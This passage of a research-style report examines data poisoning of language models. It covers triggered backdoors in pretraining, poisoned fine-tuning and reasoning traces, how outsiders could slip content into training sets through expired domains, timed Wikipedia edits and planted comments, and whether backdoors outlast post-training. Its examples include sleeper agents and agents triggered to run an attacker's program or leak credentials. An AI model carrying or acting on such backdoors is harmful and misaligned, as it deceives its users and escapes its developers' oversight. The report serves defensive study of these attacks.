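A model that assigns equal probability to 20 possible tokens at every step has a perplexity of 20. Coherent text has low perplexity because the context narrows down the next word, while random tokens have high perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, the point at which the text had noticeably degraded.

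The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. By the end of training, 250 documents had raised perplexity by more than 200. In Anthropic's account of the study, the rise was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the other three. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

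The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest dataset and 0.0035% of the 12 billion in the smallest model's standard dataset. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the attack had required 0.0035% of the training tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
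|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Attacking the largest model took less than a twentieth of the 5,400 poisoned documents that a fixed percentage would imply. The true minimum may be well below 250. Anthropic's charts show the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models starting to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, just above the number at which the attack failed.

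This is good evidence against a fixed percentage, but only for one very easy behaviour, producing gibberish. Any nonsense will do, so the model doesn't have to learn particular content or make a choice. If a supplier put the trigger in a leaflet, the hospital's assistant would produce nonsense whenever it retrieved that leaflet, and the nurse would notice the fault immediately. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that tamper with code or bypass safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible without proving that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 2,500 poisoned documents into 100 billion tokens. The trigger made the finished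 agent run the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each.

The models were also small by current standards. The largest dataset in the study was about 43 times the size of the smallest, and the number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed nearly constant across that range. A dataset of 11 trillion tokens is about 42 times the size of the study's largest. The number may stay nearly constant up to that size too, but this is an extrapolation.

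### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

Clean documents account for nearly all the terms in the training loss, but if the attacker invented the trigger, practically none of them contain it. The model therefore learns what follows the trigger almost entirely from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

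The researchers checked the result with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a published 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had saved copies at many stages of training. Starting from a copy saved halfway through, they continued training with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate, measured on single responses, was similar whatever the percentage. The researchers also poisoned copies from early, midway and near the end of training. The latest copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest, but each learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples.

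A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments, or gradient steps, that include poison. Ten poisoned documents in one batch contribute to only one adjustment, but spread over ten batches they contribute to ten. The four fully poisoned batches contained about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, which fits this idea, but the researchers leave it for others to test. If it is right, the attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned steps, which matches the number of poisoned documents only when these are spread thinly, as they probably would be in a web crawl.

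Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed. They then planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack passed an 80% success rate at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula fitted to these runs gives the success rate as

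ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β gives

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9).

Because n appears inside two logarithms, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. The formula is rough. For the smallest dataset, it predicts that about 32 examples are enough to reach the 80% mark, which is fewer than the experiments needed. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit their data.

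The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model during training, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings would therefore want to plant plenty of extra poisoned examples.

A contractor who wrote 100 of the hospital's 5,000 fine-tuning questions and answers would supply 2% of the set, which might be enough for a backdoor. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fine-tuning, 10 poisoned examples (1% of the training set) gave an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models. The models ranged from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones were not consistently harder or easier to poison.

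### When clean data changes the result

More recent experiments, however, show that adding clean data can sometimes help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, but a copy of the same model can pick up a habit by training on such output. They fine-tuned the original model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never if it didn't. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect, and even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of responses.

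Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists are ambiguous on their own. The name and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to settle on the task. Clean lists show the task without the name or the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple statistical model of this, the share of the habit that the name brings out is

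L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting German with the task and with the name. The researchers set them at 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76.

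L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/nₚ) however much clean data is added, so the attacker still needs enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect. At the end of training, 500 poisoned lists produced German in 18% of responses, and 1,500 produced it in 70%.

Clean data could also weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, two runs peaked at 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they peaked at 0% and 2%, and most batches contained no poisoned list. This sparsity can't fully explain the drop, because the attack remained effective in runs with 1,500 poisoned lists even when there was less than one per batch, and the 250 documents in the pretraining study were spread far more thinly. A page of gibberish is probably a much stronger signal than a list of numbers, so the model may not need to see it as often.

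The percentage of poisoned data still matters. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on preference training in which Rando and Tramèr failed to produce a backdoor that worked across all harmful requests when they poisoned less than about 5% of the data.

Testing datasets separately can miss a backdoor that appears only when they are combined. The hospital could train a model on the seller's dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding its pharmacists' good examples. Clarke and colleagues showed this effect in two small language models and an image classifier, but did not test pretraining.

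### False beliefs without a trigger

The false claim that two drugs are safe to take together needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the assistant to repeat it to anyone who asks. Here clean data does work against the attack, since other pages about the same drugs contradict the claim.

An idealised calculation shows the difference. Suppose a sentence about the two drugs appears in the training data with a false ending m times and a correct ending k times. The prediction that minimises the training sum gives the false ending a probability of

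m / (m + k).

Only the attacker uses an invented trigger, so k is zero and the formula gives 1, however large the dataset is. For the drug claim, 50 false statements against 50 correct ones give 50%, but against 5,000 correct ones they give 1%. If the developer doubles the crawl and finds twice as many correct statements, the attacker needs twice as many false ones to get the same result. For this kind of attack, the percentage of poisoned text matters again, but only as a share of the text on that subject. Real models also learn from related statements, so the formula only indicates the direction of the effect.

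The best-known experiment with false medical information is reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Alber, Yang and colleagues planted the information in The Pile, a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' own medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, it would be about 65,000 such documents.

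Neither figure reliably estimates what an attacker would need, because a share of the whole dataset doesn't show how much of the text on the targeted subjects was false. Of the medical concepts counted in the study's supplementary material, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. An attacker would probably need far fewer pages to mislead a model about an obscure medicine than about high blood pressure, and a nurse is more likely to look up the obscure medicine.

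Untriggered effects also seem to grow gradually. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred whatever the planted text favoured. A model with 65 million parameters did so 55.3% of the time when trained on clean data, 58.3% when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. With a hundred times as much poison, the increase over the clean-data figure was about six times as large, and there was no sudden jump like the one between 100 and 250 documents.

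An attacker may simply want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models on clean text and found that the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data. They prove that a would normally equal 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with ε, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and shifted with model size and training time. Still, the damage depended on the share, so an attacker with a fixed number of documents should do less general harm to a model trained on more data.

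More data therefore offers some protection against false beliefs and general sabotage, but little against a simple backdoor. However, Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, which an outsider can't do. Anthropic argues that getting pages into the data was always the attacker's main difficulty, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. One long page may work less well than 250 separate ones if the model needs many separate adjustments. But an attacker who needs 250 pages instead of 155,000 still has to get them collected and past the developer's filters.

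## Whether outsiders can get poisoned data into a training set

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers on poisoning assume the attacker can already change the training data, without explaining how an outsider would do so. The team found two ways for an outsider to do this, both of which exploit a delay between when someone checks a piece of content and when someone copies it.

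### Expired domains

Anyone who buys an expired domain on a dataset's list of links controls what those links deliver. Large image datasets are especially exposed. Storing the images would take hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright problems, so users download them from the original websites, perhaps years after the list came out. If a list pairs the caption "a box of aspirin" with an image on the site of a pharmacy that has closed, the domain's new owner can't change the caption but can replace the image with a picture of a different drug.

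Carlini and colleagues looked up the prices of expired domains in ten datasets and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by first buying the domains with the most images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.1% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the domains collected earliest had already lapsed.

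The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned error messages instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. Even under these rules, they recorded more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time.

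The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this attack. In one dataset, they checked every domain with more than ten images for a new owner and altered pictures. The only one they found belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

The remedy is the hash check described earlier, and six of the ten datasets now publish a hash of every image. The researchers also added an optional check to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But published hashes protect only people who check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, yet the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

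Checking hashes can also discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and recompress images, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, nearly all of them probably harmless. That may help explain why three datasets published after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

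The $60 figure does not apply to the text used to train language models. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining datasets, stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain does not change the copies already archived. The new owner's changed pages can enter a training set only if a later crawl collects them and they pass the developer's filters.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

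Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. A false statement that lasts only ten minutes stays in the training data permanently if a snapshot captures the article during that time.

An attacker didn't have to rely on luck in 2022. Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when the process would reach any article:

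expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time it reached the article last time − start of last snapshot).

In most cases the prediction was right to within about half an hour. The attacker still has to choose when to edit, because an early edit may be undone and a late one misses the snapshot. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated from 18 months of edit records that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot with the best timing.

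An attacker who wanted to change one article on a blood thinner would therefore usually fail. If the attacker tried at ten snapshots, and each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time. But editors would probably notice the repetition and block the account. Carlini and colleagues accept that blocks and limits on editing would keep anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. Smaller editions were often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest reached 25.3%.

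The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that a one-day wait would raise the share of vandalism caught on the English edition from 50% to 90%. They reported the weakness to Wikimedia, which acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since marked the old text snapshots as deprecated and offers a new kind of export. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives the reason as being able to guarantee a level of service, so the change should not be read as a fix for poisoning. The 6.5% estimate describes the old process, and someone would have to measure the new one to know whether the attack still works.

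### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia also makes up little of a modern training set, about 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and many of those let strangers add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much of what a stranger writes in a comment section would reach a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

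P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived copies with planted ones and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. Text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from a page, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filtering kept 5.5% of what remained. The product is

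0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) The table follows a million crawled pages through the process, with filtering split into its three stages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
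| Page passes English-language filter | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

At this rate, an attacker would have to go through about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). If the language filter mostly removes non-English pages, posting only on English pages would cut the number to about 2,600. Spammers with automated tools could handle any of these numbers.

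The two studies together don't establish that 6,300 comments would be enough to plant a backdoor in a large model. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. The 250 surviving comments would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison instead of 420,000, and they would be surrounded by other people's text. Short comments might still work if the number of separate training steps that include poisoned text matters more than the amount of it, but neither study tested this.

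Comments seem better suited to spreading a false belief, which takes far more of them. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested on trained models was 0.001% of all tokens. In a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, that is 110 million tokens, or 2.2 million comments. At the measured survival rate, someone would have to post about 56 million comments to get that many into the dataset. A campaign about an obscure product might need far fewer, but it would also have fewer suitable pages to post them on.

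The 3.4% figure probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. A page can display comments and still require an account, block automated posting or send new comments to a moderator. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, from a sample that does not match the one in the main text, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments had forms open to people without an account. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted only to test sites on their own computers, so they could not measure how many comments a moderator would delete. The estimate also assumes that the crawler returns after the comment appears. It covers a single open pipeline, and outsiders can't inspect the crawlers and filters that the large AI companies use.

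Buying advertisements turned out to be useless for getting text into Common Crawl's archive, where Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. Advertisements usually load when a visitor's browser runs a page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages with scripts running, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents did not become part of the page's text. The little text they did find came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers. Sponsored articles might be different, but the researchers excluded them because a publisher approves each one.

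### What the filters check

The filters removed most pages whether or not they contained planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Survival did not improve significantly when the researchers had a language model rewrite the false claims over several rounds using feedback from the filters. Both results make sense if the score depends mainly on the rest of the page. A false claim about a medicine can get through because the article above it is well written, and the attacker gains more from choosing the right page than from polishing the comment.

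In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use on real websites to feed bad material to crawlers. One tool serves computer code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Another kind of tool produces endless pages of generated text. Only 16.4% of that text originally passed filtering, but a trivial change in punctuation raised the figure to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these pipelines select documents by format without checking whether the content is correct.

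The researchers also looked for the tools' output in actual data. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools, and one of the generated pages was in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. This is more direct evidence than a simulation, because the researchers didn't put the pages there themselves. It shows that junk from outsiders can get into training data, though one page in FineWeb falls far short of a working attack.

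Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training to improve the quality of the text. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the pages paragraph by paragraph, random characters of the kind used to teach a model gibberish remained in 1.2% of them. In another attack, which paired a trigger with harmful answers, the content of the answers survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. False claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the simple backdoor from the 250-document experiment, provided the developer trained only on the rewritten text. It is much less effective against plain false statements, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve them.

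The researchers propose three changes to the pipeline, which they did not test:

- separating comments from the main text of a page, then deleting them or filtering them on their own
- giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account
- comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier

Deleting comments would be the most thorough of these measures, but developers could lose a lot of useful text, such as answers on forums where patients or programmers help each other. Website owners could also require accounts and limit how fast people post. WordPress, a common publishing system, runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in the appendix's count, so a change to its default settings could protect a large share of them.

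### Data for post-training

Post-training data is smaller and comes from fewer people, some of whom can alter it directly. In preference training, a contractor compares two replies to the same question and marks the better one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker at this stage is an annotator who can change only that mark, not the question or the replies. The contractor's ratings enter the dataset without passing through a crawler or web filter, but a few false ones may not achieve much. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may have to add a large set of poisoned preferences to mislead the training. This agrees with the experiment by Rando and Tramèr, whose general backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

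An outsider has a better chance with public fine-tuning datasets. Many of these now contain reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, and developers use them to teach smaller models to reason. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) reports about 76,000 monthly downloads for one popular collection and about 6,000 for a medical one. The hospital might well use the medical one.

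A buyer who inspects such a dataset will probably check whether the answers are right, so Chaudhari and colleagues left every question and final answer alone and changed only the reasoning in between. They chose 10 organic chemistry problems from a set of 1,000. For each, they had a model write reasoning that recommended an invented chemistry textbook, then had a model blend it into the original solution. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the whole set, it recommended the book in 79% of its answers to 100 test questions about where to learn organic chemistry, and in none of its answers on other subjects.

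The planted behaviour could also concern a subject that none of the questions mentioned. When the chemistry solutions included mentions of a particular privacy product, the model recommended it in 69% of answers to questions about online privacy. False ideas were harder to teach than advertisements. A mistaken definition of a chemical concept appeared in 43% of answers, and an exaggerated claim about online anonymity in 22%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the mistaken definition had to compete with correct information from pretraining, which fits the earlier calculation about false beliefs.

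The paper emphasises that the poisoned models did better on standard tests. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, the score rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. The comparison is with the model before any training on reasoning traces, so the gain came from the other 990 examples and the sound reasoning left in the poisoned ones. An unpoisoned copy of the dataset should help about as much. But a hospital that tried the poisoned dataset would see only that its model had improved, and would have a good reason to keep it.

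Automatic screening did poorly. The researchers first discarded traces with unusually high perplexity, but a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace's consistency. At a setting that rejected 14% of clean traces, it caught 18% of the blended ones. Applied to the set of 1,000, this would discard about 139 clean traces and leave eight of the ten poisoned ones. A chemist who read the solutions might question the repeated praise for the same book, but each trace can run to thousands of tokens, and few buyers will read them all.

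Chaudhari and colleagues measured what happens after someone trains on the poisoned set, but did not study how an attacker would persuade people to choose it. The popular collections belong to established groups, so a stranger would have to build a reputation, publish a convincing copy or take over a trusted account. A signature check would expose a copy or a hijacked account, unless the attacker also had the signing key. It would not detect poisoned traces that the publisher had included unknowingly.

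## Whether injected behaviour survives later training

Poisoned web pages that get past a developer's filters enter only the pretraining data. The developer then post-trains the model on cleaner data, and a customer such as the hospital may fine-tune it again. If this later training removes the injected behaviour, an attacker who can only publish web pages has little to gain. Otherwise, every application built on the model inherits that behaviour.

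It is plausible that injected behaviour survives later training, and also plausible that it doesn't. A model uses the same parameters for many purposes, so training it for one purpose disturbs what it learned for others, and even unrelated training can gradually remove a backdoor. But clean examples are unlikely to contain the trigger, so training on them does not directly counteract the backdoor.

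### The 2024 studies

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others fine-tuned backdoors into language models, which they called sleeper agents, and then tried to remove the backdoors. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive further fine-tuning, training on human preferences and even adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training hid the backdoors better by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more accurately.

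In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pointed out that an attacker would need access after pretraining to plant such backdoors. They instead poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens and trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on it. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean fine-tuning and preference training. One trigger made the models produce gibberish, another made them repeat their private prompts, and an attack without a trigger made them favour certain products and false facts. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish attack also worked with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

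### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger was meant to make the finished agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through clean post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

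The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to plant it somewhere the agent reads. The ordinary trigger was a company's name in a file path, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. The researchers tested each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts. The table gives the attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

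| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-attempt rates show what would happen if the agent met the trigger once. They also reveal that the rare trigger's successes were concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on

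1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%. On the prompts where the attack worked at all, it worked in about one attempt in six, and on the rest it failed all 32 times. Results also varied widely between training runs. The 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt rate ranged from 0.2% to 4.0% with the rare trigger and from 37.2% to 61.8% with the ordinary one.

The gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the prompts used with them. The prompts with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set up software, where downloading and running a script is normal. For the rare trigger, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. An agent that has learned to run the attacker's script may be more willing to do so when the user has asked for something similar.

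The backdoor in the largest model survived post-training. With the ordinary trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before post-training, the rate averaged only 30.2% because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so fine-tuning made the backdoor usable. The study therefore has no reliable baseline for measuring how much of the original association post-training removed.

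The attack nearly disappeared with less poisoned data. The researchers tested these smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model, using only the rare trigger, and had the resources for just one training run per amount.

| Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
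| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The last row amounts to about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts. The same tasks without the trigger produced none, so some of the backdoor remained, but an attacker could hardly rely on it. The smallest amount of poisoned data succeeded slightly more often than 20 times as much, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. In five further runs with only 250 poisoned documents each, the attack never succeeded after post-training. One of those runs used the ordinary trigger on the largest model. The researchers did not test that trigger on that model with 2,500 documents, so nobody knows whether the more effective trigger would still work at 0.0005%.

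### Stating a rule and showing examples

The results above come from poisoned documents that read like ordinary technical notes and state as a rule that the attacker's command is the accepted response to the trigger. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrating the behaviour through invented conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the command. The conversations worked much less well. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts with the ordinary trigger was 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the stated rule. With the rare trigger, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

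The researchers suggest that sample conversations teach a model how to reply in a certain kind of chat, and that post-training overwrites this pattern with many thousands of clean conversations in the developer's own format. A stated rule is learned more like a fact. Clean conversations show the agent how to use its tools but rarely contradict the false fact, so the agent can still act on it in a format that was absent from the poisoned data. In the hospital's case, pages stating that one inhaler is the standard treatment might have a more lasting effect than sample chats in which an assistant recommends it.

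The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation. The documents that stated the rule also came in 50 writing styles, compared with 20 for the conversations, and the greater variety may have helped. Behaviour taught through examples can also survive later training, at least when it is simple. Zhang and colleagues used sample conversations in their 2024 experiments, and the gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts after post-training.

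### Planted preferences that faded

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* gives defenders more reason for optimism. Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments reach a training set, and also trained models on text that favoured one of two rival brands and contained no trigger. They then compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. On this measure, a score of 50% means no overall preference.

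Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning on chat and safety data, the poisoned model scored 54.0% and the unpoisoned one 51.3%. The table shows how much higher the poisoned models scored than the clean ones at each size. The last column is the difference after fine-tuning divided by the difference before.

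| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The last two rows rest on very small differences, measured with 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of brands, so their order means little, but the overall decline is clearer. More poison made little lasting difference in the largest model. With 0.001% of tokens poisoned, the increase was 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after, so a hundred times as much poison added only 0.3 points after fine-tuning.

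Planted preferences do not always fade. In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues found that their models still favoured the planted products after both fine-tuning and preference training. Graf and colleagues took their three brand pairs and their measure from that study. The amount of poison does not explain why the two studies' results differ. Zhang and colleagues divided their 100 million poisoned tokens among at least 50 comparisons, or no more than 2 million each, while Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands. The two teams fine-tuned their models on different data, which may have mattered more.

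### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues measured the decay of a backdoor that made the Pythia model switch from English to German. Once the attack succeeded almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poison. They tested only three distributions and drew no conclusion about which makes the backdoor last longest. They did not put the gibberish models from their 250-document experiment through post-training.

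In a separate test near the end of Pythia's training, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Clean training also quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident while it still worked.

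Training directly against the bad behaviour reduced it much faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which discourages switching to German whether or not the trigger is present. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't deliberately choose such examples.

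Ordinary safety training may sometimes remove a backdoor by chance, because it discourages harmful answers and so opposes any backdoor meant to produce them. This may be why the harmful-request backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did not survive. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar case. Poisoned examples among the refusals used in fine-tuning created a backdoor, and clean preference training that favoured harmless replies deactivated it in models of three sizes. The sleeper agents are an exception, since some of them withstood training designed to remove their bad behaviour. Safety training would not oppose a backdoor that recommends one company's inhaler, because it does not discourage naming a legitimate product.

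The hospital might instead download a backdoored model and fine-tune it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this case with programming agents. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three models so that a trigger made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work before applying reinforcement learning. The table gives single-attempt success rates, each from 100 tests.

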